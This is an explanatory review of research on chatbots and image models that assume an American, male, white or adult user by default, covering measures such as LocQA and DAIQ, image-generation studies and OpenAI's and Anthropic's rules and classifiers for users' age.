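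Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and wrote answers for 49 locales, each a country paired with a language. Canada, for example, appears once for English and once for French. The translators had to avoid revealing the country. In Hebrew, they used the general word for a parliament, because "Knesset" would have pointed to Israel.

The researchers asked 32 models the questions without giving them instructions or examples. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then listed which of the known answers each reply presented as correct. People checked a sample of 80 of its judgments and agreed with 92% of them.

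### Counting American answers

LocQA's global bias score measures how far models favour the American answer when someone asks in another language:

global bias = observed rate of US answers − expected rate of US answers

The observed rate is the share of questions for which the model's reply includes the US answer. The researchers calculate the expected rate from the answer key. For each question, they find the share of the language's locales where the right answer matches the US answer, then average these shares over all the questions. They calculate the score separately for each of the 11 languages other than English and average the results, so Spanish, with 20 locales, counts the same as Japanese, with one.

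The next four examples are questions in French, for which LocQA has seven locales: Belgium, Canada, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, France, Haiti, Mali and Switzerland.

| Question | US answer | French-speaking locales with the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of a stop sign | Octagon | All seven |
| Household electric plug | Flat pins | Canada and Haiti |
| Emergency phone number | 911 | Canada |
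| National currency | US dollar | None |

The expected rate is (7/7 + 2/7 + 1/7 + 0/7) / 4, or 36%. Suppose a model replies "octagon", "flat pins", "911" and "the euro". Three of its four replies match the US answer, so the observed rate is 75% and the global bias is 0.75 − 0.36 = 0.39.

Without the subtraction, "octagon" would count as evidence of American bias, although it is correct in all seven places. A raw count would also be misleading when comparing topics. Replies to questions about law, such as whether carrying pepper spray is illegal, included the US answer 58.9% of the time. But many countries have the same rules as the United States, so the expected rate was 53.8% and the bias was only about 0.05. For questions about the state and its infrastructure, the observed rate was lower, at 40.6%, but the expected rate was 10.3%, so the bias was about 0.30.

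### The size of the American default

Across all models, half of the replies included the US answer, compared with an expected 26%, so the average global bias was 0.24. The models' scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

Mor-Lan and colleagues call it erasure when the American answer replaces the local one, which happened in 6.5% of replies. Asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, one model gave 1787, the year the US Constitution was signed. In another 8.7%, which they call selection, the model chose an answer that is right in the United States and in some places where the language is spoken, but wrong in others. For example, "911" as a reply to a question in Spanish about the emergency number is the wrong number in Spain.

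The largest category, at 17.5%, was intrusion, in which the model gave the local answer and added the American one. When asked in Korean for "my" international phone code, a model listed the codes for South Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan. A reader can still find the right code in such a reply. Erasure, the clearest case of a silent population default, affected about one reply in 15.

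A model can get a low global score by often giving no recognisable answer, as well as by adapting well to other countries. The judge found no recognisable answer in 18.2% of replies, with individual models ranging from 5% to 51%. Models that named an answer more often also tended to have higher bias scores (r = 0.80), since a reply with no answer cannot contain the American one. The test treats a model that sensibly asks "Which country are you in?" the same as one that goes off topic. When the researchers left out replies with no answer, the ranking of the models stayed similar but not identical (rank correlation 0.81).

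The LocQA questions are also unusual because the researchers chose every one for its dependence on place. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used information requests that people had typed to chatbots in English. A reply failed if the request named no country and the reply assumed American laws, institutions or norms without saying that it applied to the United States. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 9.13% of requests overall. With web search switched on, the rate was 13.13%. The country hardly matters for many of the requests, so 9% is substantial. It may also be an underestimate, because the model that judged the replies found only about three quarters of the failures that people had marked across the study's criteria.

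### Large and small countries that share a language

A second LocQA score, the regional score, compares locales within one language. For each locale, the researchers count the questions for which the model's reply contains that locale's answer. They divide this count by the total for all the language's locales to get the locale's observed share. The expected share comes from a similar count of the answer key, in which an answer common to m locales adds m to the count for each of them.

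regional score = observed share / expected share

A score above 1 means a locale's answers make up more than their expected share, and a score below 1 means they make up less. Suppose Brazil and Portugal have different answers to ten questions, so each has an expected share of 50%. A model gives Brazil's answer to nine of them and Portugal's to three, sometimes offering both. Brazil's observed share is 9/12, or 75%, so its regional score is 1.5. Portugal's is 0.5. To summarise a model in one number, the researchers take the average distance from 1, which here is 0.5.

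In Spanish, the models favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Scores were also low for English speakers outside the United States, in Australia, New Zealand and South Africa.

A locale's score rose with the logarithm of the number of people there who speak the language. Each tenfold increase in speakers added about 0.19 to the score, so a locale with 100 million speakers would score about 0.38 higher than one with 1 million. The logarithm accounted for 41% of the variation between locales, compared with 14% for the plain number of speakers.

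That leaves more than half the variation unexplained. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has tens of millions of French speakers, far more than Belgium or Switzerland, yet models neglect it. The amount of text a country puts online probably matters as well as its population, though Mor-Lan and colleagues did not test this.

### The effect of instruction tuning

Developers train a base language model to predict text, then use instruction tuning to turn it into an assistant that follows requests. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions, giving both the same three solved examples (a sum, the largest ocean and the planet nearest the sun) so that the base models would follow the format. Tuning raised the global bias in every family of models but tended to reduce the regional bias.

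Both changes seem to happen because tuned models list more answers. A base model asked in Portuguese for the national currency might say "the real", which is right for Brazil but wrong for Portugal. A tuned model might say "the real in Brazil, the euro in Portugal and the dollar in the United States". The longer reply covers both Brazil and Portugal, so their regional scores move towards 1. It also includes the US answer, so the global bias goes up.

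Every tuned model gave more answers per question than its base version, and global bias rose most where the number of answers rose most (r = 0.95). Part of this correlation is automatic, because every American answer a model adds increases both quantities. The link between longer lists and lower regional bias was weaker (r = 0.47) and could be due to chance (p = 0.146).

Mor-Lan and colleagues suggest that tuning teaches models to seem helpful by offering a variety of answers. This doesn't explain why the extra country is so often the United States instead of, say, Angola. The original training text is a likely reason. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, note that only about 8% of the text used to train Meta's Llama 3 was in languages other than English. Much of the English text on the web comes from the United States, which probably makes a model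 more likely to add an American example than one from elsewhere. No experiment has yet separated this influence from the choices of the people who write and rate the tuning examples.

### When the question names the country

Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated the test with prompts such as "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" For models that got more than 70% of these questions right, higher accuracy was correlated with a larger share of American answers among the remaining errors (r = 0.64).

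That share can rise while the number of American errors falls. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 20% of its errors are American, it makes six American errors. If a better model gets 90 right and 40% of its errors are American, it makes four. The finding therefore shows that the American default is harder to remove than other mistakes.

Veselovsky and colleagues, who got "orange" and then "green" when they asked about pumpkins in Japanese, measure the benefit of naming the country more directly. Their explicit–implicit localization gap is

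gap = accuracy in English with "I live in [country]" − accuracy in the local language without it

Explicit localization means adapting to a country the user names, and implicit localization means adapting to the language alone. The gap between the two was smaller in larger models. It was 35 percentage points for the version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 22 for the version with 27 billion.

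Each question in the test had two options, one of them American, so guessing would score 50%. The smaller Gemma model adapted very little when it wasn't told the country.

| Type of question | Local answer chosen, country not stated | Local answer chosen, country stated |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43% | 100% |
| Personal names | 61% | 91% |
| Cultural questions written by another model | 56% | 79% |
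| Questions from CulturalBench, an existing test | 75% | 86% |

The model did worse than guessing on questions about cities that left out the country, but made no mistakes once the country was included. It already had the right answers and failed to select them. On the cultural questions, the errors that remain when the country is included may come from missing knowledge.

Another experiment supports this reading without adding a country to the prompt. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity with and without the line about where the user lived, and calculated the average difference. They then added this difference to the model's activity while it answered ordinary questions, a technique called steering. A difference calculated only from questions about names raised the share of local answers about cities from 43% to 67%. Since that difference contained no facts about cities,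 the model must already have had them. A more general version of the technique also helped when the options came from several different countries, which suggests that steering does more than push the model away from the American option.

When Veselovsky and colleagues asked for short stories, naming the country made the stories more alike and more stereotyped. Steering reduced both problems, but users of an ordinary chatbot can't do it. A lack of variety does no harm when a question has one correct answer, such as what the emergency number is.

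Very small models may not benefit much from knowing the country. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) wrote pairs of English questions with identical wording but different answers in two countries, such as which agency publishes the census, and checked whether a model's preference shifted to the right answer for each country. When the prompt supplied the country, the preference of a model with 3 billion parameters shifted correctly in only 21.4% of pairs. Labelling every training document with its web address, country and continent raised the figure to 24.1%. Model size made a much bigger difference. Without the labels, going from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters raised the figure from 6.0% to 21.4%.

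### Extra answers that may help the reader

The global bias score counts any reply that gives the US answer as equally American, whether or not it also gives the local answer, which is debatable. A Korean speaker who asks for a phone code may be living in Los Angeles, and a list labelled by country serves that person and a reader in Seoul equally well. The labels also show which country each answer assumes, so the default is no longer silent.

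Mor-Lan and colleagues object that the additions are lopsided, because models keep returning to the United States for comparison. This is a fair complaint about whom the extra answers serve, since a reader in Korea might find a list that includes Japan and China more useful. But an unneeded line about America does far less damage than a wrong emergency number, and combining the two in one score obscures that difference, so erasure and selection are better guides to the risk of harm.

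The score has another weakness in languages with several locales. Suppose a model answers the four French questions by listing the correct answer for all seven locales, without mentioning the United States. Its lists will still include "octagon", "flat pins" and "911", so it gets the same score of 0.39 as the model that gave only those answers and the euro. The problem is worse in Spanish, because LocQA counts the United States as one of the 20 Spanish-speaking locales, so a complete list would always include the US answer.

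Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese have only one locale each in LocQA, so a model that gives only the correct answer in these languages scores zero. Averaging only those four languages would give a cleaner measure of American bias, but it would leave out most of the locales.

### Guessing the likeliest user

Defaulting to the most likely user is arguably rational, since any single answer will be wrong for somebody. The United States has more users than any other country, at least for some chatbots, and Anthropic put the US share of Claude use at 21.6% in 2025. With no other clue, the American answer would be the best single guess, but it would still be wrong for almost four in five users.

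The language of a question is also a clue to the user's country. Most people who write in Indonesian live in Indonesia, so an answer written for the United States will probably not suit them. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English*, more than half of active ChatGPT users now write mainly in languages other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic.

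The argument works better as a defence of regional bias. Suppose 90% of a language's speakers live in one country and 10% in another. A model that always gives the larger country's answer is right for 90% of them. A model that picks between the two at random is right for only half, but it gets a perfect regional score on LocQA because the score weights every locale equally. If the aim is to be right for the most speakers, the models' bias towards populous countries is partly sensible. The bias is also smaller than the differences in population, since having ten times as many speakers added only 0.19 to a locale's score.

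The model can avoid guessing the country by giving both countries' answers, with labels. That reply is right for everyone and gets a perfect regional score. When there are too many differences to list, the model can ask which country applies, because a 10% chance of sending someone to the wrong emergency number easily justifies a short question.

### Why language is not enough

Developers could try to remove the American default by having the model answer for the country where most speakers of the language live, but people who speak it elsewhere could then get the wrong country's rules. Wang and Suresh gave seven models 60 legal and administrative topics, such as unemployment insurance, in English and in Chinese, without naming a country. When they told the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the English replies relied on American rules and 53.3% of the Chinese replies relied on China's.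 A Chinese speaker who has lost a job in Chicago could therefore be told about unemployment benefits in China instead of the United States.

The country whose rules a model assumed depended more on the language of the question than on the developer's home country. Under the same instruction, the three Chinese-made models used American rules in 81.1% of their English replies and Chinese rules in 0.6%. Questions in Chinese almost never led to a reply based mainly on American rules. This is consistent with the LocQA finding that replies in languages other than English more often add an American answer to the local one than replace it. Wang and Suresh recorded only the main country in each reply, so their figures would not show such additions.

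The wording of a company's instructions to the model also matters. With no added instruction, the four American-made models settled on one country's rules in 37.1% of replies. Telling them to answer "directly and concisely" barely changed the figure, to 38.3%, but telling them to give only one answer roughly doubled it, to 75.6%. A developer can therefore ask for short replies without making the default much worse, but asking for a single answer removes the comparisons and general explanations that might have alerted the reader that the rules vary by country.

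Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask for the location when the rules depend on it. If it has to answer first, it should briefly compare several countries or open by naming the country it has assumed. They warn that frequent questions could burden newcomers who don't yet know the local terms, and that long comparisons are hard to read. Nobody has yet tested whether naming the country helps people notice that they are reading another country's rules.

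## Whom a model imagines when no person is described

A reply often shows which country a model has assumed, because a currency or a phone number belongs to a particular place. An assumption about the person asking is harder to see. If a chatbot answers a question about investing as though a well-off man had typed it, the reply may look neutral. Researchers have therefore looked for these assumptions indirectly, by asking models to guess who wrote a question, or by having them draw or invent people and counting who appears.

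### Guessing who asked

In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions on subjects such as finance, healthcare and travel. The questions give no sign of who is asking, and the researchers told the models to infer the writer's gender, race, income, location and education. In the paper's example, the question is "What should I know before going on a cruise?" One model inferred that the writer was a white woman. Its reasoning was that she was planning ahead, which it took as a sign she was a woman, and that white people take more cruises. It also inferred that she was well off, that she lived in a city near a cruise terminal, and that she was well educated because she was looking for information.

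The study's main measure is the response rate, calculated separately for each attribute:

response rate = questions for which the model names a group / all questions

If a model attributes 120 of the 212 questions to men and 40 to women, and answers "unknown" for the other 52, its response rate for gender is 160/212, or 75%. The ideal rate is zero, because nothing in the questions supports a guess. The rate measures how often a model guesses, so a model that picked a gender at random for every question would score 100%. The split between the groups shows which one the model guesses more often.

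GPT-4.1 Mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku almost always guessed all five attributes, while GPT-5 almost never did. Larger models did not consistently guess less than smaller ones. Some models avoided guessing only certain attributes. Qwen2.5-72B seldom guessed the writer's race or gender but guessed their education for more than 95% of the questions, perhaps because its developers had trained it to be careful about race and gender.

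When the models did guess, they tended to guess that the writer was male, white, urban, well educated and well off. Hardly any model guessed that a writer was Black or lived in the countryside. The tendency to guess men varied more between models. Sample sizes in a later part of the study imply that GPT-4.1 Mini attributed 157 questions to men and 53 to women, while Gemini 2.5 Pro attributed 57 to men and 82 to women. Models often gave no real reason for guessing a man, but cited empathy, caregiving or planning when they guessed a woman.

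### The instruction to guess

A model with a high response rate may be following instructions, because the researchers told the models to "decide on the best options", listed two options for each attribute and did not offer "unknown". Panda and colleagues reply to this objection that a person would decline to answer, but they argue this from the norms of careful annotation and give no figures for people facing the same two options.

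The forced choice also makes the models' lean toward white writers look more extreme. Suppose a model assigns an 85% probability to a writer being white rather than Black. If it always names the more likely option, it will answer "white" 212 times out of 212, even though about 32 of those answers would be wrong if the 85% estimate is accurate. A designer who gives every patient the most common dose follows the same rule. The near-total absence of Black writers therefore shows which group the models rate as more likely, but not by how much.

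Panda and colleagues also tried a second set of instructions, which told the models to avoid stereotypes and answer "Unknown" if there were no clear clues. Guesses about gender and race almost disappeared. Some guesses of high education remained, and Claude 3.5 Haiku kept guessing more than the others. Changing the instructions is an easy remedy, but the result lends some support to the objection, because many models abstained once the instructions allowed it. Since the new instructions both warned against stereotypes and added the "Unknown" option, the experiment cannot show how much of the original guessing came from the lack of that option.

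A model that declines to guess when asked may still make assumptions when it writes. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about a user and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's flat. Depending on the model, between 35% and 49% of the claims about the user had no adequate support in the three facts. For GPT-5.5, a successor to the cautious GPT-5, the figure was 38.5%. Most of the unsupported claims were inventions, and only about a quarter were stereotypes. These tasks also invite invention, some more than others, and the share of unsupported claims was 27% for the most concrete kind of task and 59% for the most imaginative.

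Sun and colleagues also had each model check its own work for unsupported claims. Models that flagged fewer tended to have made more, according to an independent judge. With only 12 models this could be chance, but it is a reason not to treat GPT-5's abstentions as proof that its ordinary answers are free of assumptions.

### Neutral answers and answers for men and women

Panda and colleagues tested ordinary answers more directly in three models. For each question they collected a neutral answer, an answer for a man and an answer for a woman. They compared these using a program that converts text into numbers and places passages with similar meanings close together. If a model assumes nothing about gender, its neutral answer should be equally close to the other two. They report that in all three models it was closer to the answer for whichever gender the model had guessed.

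The differences were small. For the questions that GPT-4.1 Mini had attributed to men, the average distance from the neutral answer was 0.93 for the man's version and 0.96 for the woman's. Across the three models, the effect ranged from almost nothing to about half a standard deviation. When asked about the benefits of mutual funds, GPT-4.1 Mini stressed diversification and professional management in both the neutral answer and the man's. The woman's answer added saving in small amounts and planning for major life goals.

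The reported distances look more like similarities. On the usual scale for such comparisons, 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated, so a distance of 0.93 would be strange for two answers about mutual funds. If the figures are similarities, the result is reversed.

Even if the distances are right, they may not show that the neutral answer was written for a man. Mentioning an unexpected gender may lead the model to add material, which would move that answer away from the neutral one. The result may also depend on how the researchers indicated the person's gender. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different signals of the same identity, such as a stated label or a dialect, change a model's answers in different ways.

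A woman may also lose nothing by getting the neutral answer, since good advice about mutual funds is mostly the same for everyone. The right answer about water for infants or emergency numbers, however, depends on the person. Of the five attributes, income probably matters most, because a model that assumes a well-off reader could leave out financial aid, like the hypothetical assistant that dropped the Pell Grant. But the published comparison covers only gender.

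### Default people in images

An image model has to give a photorealistic person some apparent demographic traits, even when the prompt specifies none. Balestri (*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, 2026) generated 3,200 images with two commercial models, using four phrases that most people would treat as interchangeable. Each model produced 400 images per phrase, and software classified the faces.

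| Phrase | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Overall, GPT drew men in 70.6% of its images and Gemini drew women in 93.7%. The pooled figure, 61.5% women, is closer to even than either model's own. Changing "a human being" to "someone" in the prompt took GPT's images from almost entirely male to nearly three quarters female. Balestri, who could examine only the images and not the training, suggests that Gemini's developers may have overcorrected for an older male bias.

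The racial default stayed the same, with the software classifying about 96% of the faces from each model as white, whatever the phrase. The average estimated age was 31.7 for GPT and 26.5 for Gemini, and children and old people rarely appeared. A designer who relied on these models to illustrate "people" would therefore leave out nearly all children and old people. These figures are the software's estimates for invented faces, and the ages in particular may be rough.

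Image models seem to show a wider range of faces when the prompt names an occupation. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) examined 8,000 images of people at work from four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of free image models, and found that 59.1% appeared white. The share rose slightly, from 56.7% in the oldest version to 62.0% in the newest. The newest version was also more sensitive to wording than the oldest. Across five phrasings of the same request, the standard deviation in the share of men was 9.6 percentage points in the oldest version and 13.3 in the newest.

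Describing the person in a prompt does not always correct a model's default. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has three prompts for each of 1,831 scenes: one that leaves an attribute open, one that asks for the stereotype and one that asks for its opposite. Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and it still drew a man in every sampled image when the prompt asked for "a woman mover".

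In scenes where all three of Qwen-Image's pictures from neutral prompts showed the stereotype, it followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. It drew the stereotype in 31% of the images that should have shown the opposite. Dai and colleagues chose these scenes from 4,705 candidates because Qwen-Image already leaned towards the stereotype in them, so the figures apply only to its strong defaults. They still complicate the idea of a selection failure, because Qwen-Image can presumably draw women, but a strong default sometimes overrides an explicit request for a woman.

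### Invented people in text

Language models show similar defaults when they invent people. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave five models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to describe the person behind each set. The personas' average age was 28 to 32. Most lived in large American cities, with London the main exception, and worked in fields that require a good education. Four of the models made at least 88% of their personas white. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 62% white and 35% Asian.

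GPT-4o had produced the answers while simulating 655 women and 171 men aged about 19, so the answers were not neutral. The five models were given only the answers, and made the personas about ten years older. The personas' gender varied widely between models. GPT-3.5 made 91% of its personas women and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88%, while the smaller of two Llama models made all of its personas men. GPT-4o made 29% of its personas non-binary. All five models are now old, but the pattern resembles the one in the images, with a shared default for age and race and opposite defaults for gender.

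The default character can be even narrower. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four newer models, using requests no more specific than "Write a story". Two thirds contained some combination of the name Elias, a lighthouse and a keeper. Low variety in fiction does little direct harm, but it shows how strongly a model can favour one answer when nothing in the request calls for it.

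When a prompt names a group, a model can also default to a particular kind of member. In *Analysing LLM Persona Generation and Fairness Interpretation in Polarised Geopolitical Contexts* (2026), Gemma 3 27B was asked to describe a child whom a journalist meets. It chose a ten-year-old girl, explaining that a journalist would want a child old enough to express her thoughts. That choice is sensible for an interview, but a model that pictured the same child when a parent asked about a cough would repeat the mistake of suggesting water to the parents of young babies.

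In another explanation, Gemma wrote that choosing "she" "avoids defaulting to male". A model's explanation of its choice may not give the real cause, but other results also suggest that some models now tend to avoid the traditional male default. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, asked each of six leading models 30 times to create a chief executive in the United States. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, compared with 33% of real American chief executives.

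Whether that is a failure depends on the purpose. Unlike a child's drug dose, the gender of a single invented executive can't be wrong, so any error lies in the pattern across many characters. Zheng and colleagues argue that a simulation of the workforce should match the 33%, but that characters in general should reflect the whole population, which is about half female. The models produced too many women by either standard. In a larger test, the researchers scored how far models' characters diverged from the population, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Replacing population shares with equal shares for every group changed the scores by 0.28 to 0.36 on average, so the choice of standard can greatly affect the result.

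A model's lean toward men or women can also reverse with the task. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) asked models who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks, then had them write scripts for films, podcasts and other media about a person doing the same thing. By a rough conversion from a five-point scale, men accounted for 44% when the models answered the question and 66% when they invented a protagonist. For cooks, the figure rose from 16% to 79%. The script figures are closer to film and television, where about three quarters of characters are men.

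This comparison weakens the link between DAIQ's guesses and ordinary use, because what a model states about a group can differ from what it writes. The error could go in either direction. Kazemi and colleagues found the largest shifts towards men in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili. When they asked in English for Indian, Kenyan or Nigerian characters, the shift was small and could have been due to chance, so testing only in English would have missed most of the shift towards men.

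When asked for balanced representation or told not to default to a man, seven of the eight models overcorrected, producing a higher share of women than in the local survey results. Similar overcorrection during training might explain the female chief executives, though nobody has tested this.

### Default raters

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, for example to label comments as offensive. A model's default then affects which judgments count, even though the model describes nobody. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 freely downloadable models with 971 people who had rated the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments on five-point scales.

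They compared whole distributions of ratings, because an average can hide disagreement. Four men and four women rated one comment. Two of the men chose the second point on the scale and two the third, while two of the women chose the first, one the third and one the fifth. Both groups have the same average. The study's similarity score instead measures how far ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other:

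similarity = 1 − (average number of steps each rating must move) / 4

Turning the men's ratings into the women's takes an average of one step per rating, so the similarity is 0.75. Similarity ranges from 0, when the two groups' ratings are at opposite ends of the scale, to 1, when their distributions are identical.

When they weren't told whose view to take, the models matched white and college-educated raters best. Instruction-tuned models were closer to white raters than to Black raters by an average of 0.047 in similarity, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one step. The models matched men and women equally well, so they didn't show the male default found in other tests. Most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest raters, while models without that tuning were generally closest to the oldest.

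Telling instruction-tuned models to answer as a Black rater made their ratings less like those of Black raters, especially for offensiveness. Black raters rated the comments 0.052 more offensive than average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings of offensiveness were almost exactly average, yet asking for a woman's view raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The models seem to have exaggerated how easily each group takes offence. Occhipinti and colleagues studied only three tasks in English, with about six ratings per text, but they advise against using such instructions instead of recruiting raters from those groups.

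Naming the group can help more when the task calls for a tailored answer. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) asked eight models that accept spoken questions to tailor their answers to the speaker's age or gender. Most adapted poorly from the voice alone, even though they often recognised what kind of person was speaking. Stating the age or gender in text improved the answers considerably, but in a separate test it also strengthened the models' stereotypes about women and elderly people.

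## Chatbots that assume the user is an adult

Researchers usually have to infer a chatbot's assumptions from its replies, but OpenAI and Anthropic have written down what theirs should assume about age. OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how it wants its models to behave. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model Claude and uses it in training. When a user's age is unknown, Anthropic wants Claude to assume the user is an adult, while OpenAI says ChatGPT will default to its rules for teenagers.

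### What the companies wrote down

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Claude to treat a user as a fairly trusted adult member of the public unless something suggests otherwise. If explicit or implicit signs suggest that the user is a minor, Claude should lean towards replies that suit a younger person, but it should not draw conclusions about age from indirect or inconclusive evidence. A 13-year-old who types one line about rapid weight loss gives no clear sign of being 13, and would presumably get the answer meant for an adult.

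When Claude cannot identify a user, the constitution also calls for it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the message and look for the reply that works best across all of them. Askell and colleagues propose this mainly for requests that a few people might misuse, but it would work equally well for a question that a few children might ask.

Anthropic's default assumption that users are adults partly reflects its account rules. Claude.ai's terms require users to be at least 18, or older where local law sets a higher age, according to ConductAtlas' *Minimum Age and COPPA Compliance*. But other companies can build products for children on Claude. Anthropic says it may give these companies a child-safety prompt (standing instructions for the model), but warns that such measures can fail and that the companies need their own safeguards.

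OpenAI allows teenagers to use ChatGPT, and in December 2025 it added principles to its Model Spec for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, models should put a teenager's safety ahead of other goals, encourage support from people offline, and neither talk down to teenagers nor treat them as adults. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) says the company will apply the under-18 experience whenever it is not confident of someone's age or has incomplete information.

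The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) puts rules that vary with a user's age at the "system" level, which only OpenAI can set and which neither users nor businesses that build on its models can override. On paper, then, a teenager cannot get the adult version of ChatGPT just by asking.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a further update in August 2026 on how models should relate to teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* quotes some of the rules. A model should not suggest that it has personal feelings for a user under 18, claim to be conscious, or take part in first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even if it isn't graphic.

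In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including care for the people affected. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other evidence should shape a model's understanding of what someone wants. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that under the revision a model should use context without overgeneralising from it, cover the possibilities when a request is ambiguous, and ask for clarification when necessary. Applied to age, this would often mean including the advice a younger reader needs, as a reply about a sick child does when it gives advice for each age band.

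### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it was working on a system to estimate whether a user is over or under 18. *Building towards age prediction* conceded that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age. OpenAI began rolling out the system on 20 January 2026. In August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study features. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, these switch on automatically if users state an age from 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18.

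OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as account age, the times of day when someone is active, usage patterns over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds general topics of conversation. These signals are all indirect, so a mother who opened an account last month and mostly uses it in the evening to help with algebra homework could produce signals much like her son's.

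A prediction of a user's age can override the date of birth they gave at sign-up. Teen mode then reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. It also removes advertisements. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, the instructions for adults balance safety, helpfulness and the user's autonomy, and the teen instructions add safeguards suited to teenagers' development.

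When the system moves an adult into teen mode, they get an email and a prompt to verify their age. Persona, an outside company, asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If Persona confirms that the person is 18 or older, the restrictions end and OpenAI stops predicting their age. In January OpenAI promised that wrongly classified users would "always" have a quick way to verify their age. By November, according to the help page, verification was not available for every account, though adults moved into teen mode by an updated prediction could still use it at any time.

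This appeal helps only adults whom the system mistakes for minors. A 15-year-old in adult mode gets no email and may not want to complain, so OpenAI would not learn from appeals how often its system leaves minors unprotected. The announcement and the help page give no error rate for either group, though the help page acknowledges that prediction "is not perfect".

### The arithmetic of a rare group

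Even an accurate classifier will flag many adults as minors if most users are adults. Suppose 10 of every 100 users are minors, and a classifier is right 90% of the time for each group. It correctly flags 9 of the 10 minors and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 adults. Half of the people it flags are adults, and one minor remains in adult mode.

In general, if π is the share of users who are minors, s the share of minors whom the classifier flags, and t the share of adults whom it leaves alone, then

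share of flagged users who are minors = π × s / (π × s + (1 − π) × (1 − t))

With π at 0.1 and both s and t at 0.9, this gives 0.09 / 0.18, or 50%. If only 2% of users were minors, the same classifier would flag about 12 of every 100 users, and about 10 of those would be adults. Claude.ai's age limit of 18 should leave it with a smaller share of minors, so weak evidence of youth would more often be wrong there. This is one argument for the caution in Claude's constitution.

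Defaulting to teen mode when unsure means flagging more people as minors. The table compares four rules for 1,000 users, 100 of them minors. The cautious classifier is hypothetical and correctly classifies 99% of minors and 80% of adults.

| Rule | Minors in adult mode | Adults in teen mode |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone as an adult | 100 | 0 |
| Classifier that is right for 90% of each group | 10 | 90 |
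| Cautious classifier | 1 | 180 |
| Treat everyone as a teenager | 0 | 900 |

The best rule depends on how harmful each mistake is. Let h be the average harm to a minor who gets the adult version and c the average harm to an adult who gets the teen version. Switching from the 90% classifier to the cautious one protects 9 more minors and restricts 90 more adults, so it is worthwhile if h is more than 10 times c. Treating everyone as a teenager would protect one more minor and restrict another 720 adults, so it would be worthwhile only if h were more than 720 times c.

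These ratios vary by topic. An adult loses little if ChatGPT declines to describe a dangerous viral challenge, while a 13-year-old who attempts it could die. A novelist who can't get help with a violent scene loses more. A company could therefore set stricter rules for some topics instead of switching a whole account from one mode to the other.

Small error rates also affect many people at ChatGPT's scale. OpenAI claimed over a billion weekly users in September 2026. If 10% were minors and the classifier classified 99% of each group correctly, about a million minors would remain in adult mode and about 9 million adults would be in teen mode.

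### Tests of answers to children

The Youth AI Safety Institute's 2026 survey found that 67% of Americans aged 9 to 17 had used an AI chatbot, and that 40% named ChatGPT. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children's use of technology. It takes money from AI companies, including some whose products it tests, but says it has full editorial independence.

The survey includes children too young for either mode. OpenAI wrote its under-18 principles for ages 13 to 17, and the predictor only separates people under 18 from adults. A nine-year-old who uses an older sibling's account will get, at best, rules designed for teenagers.

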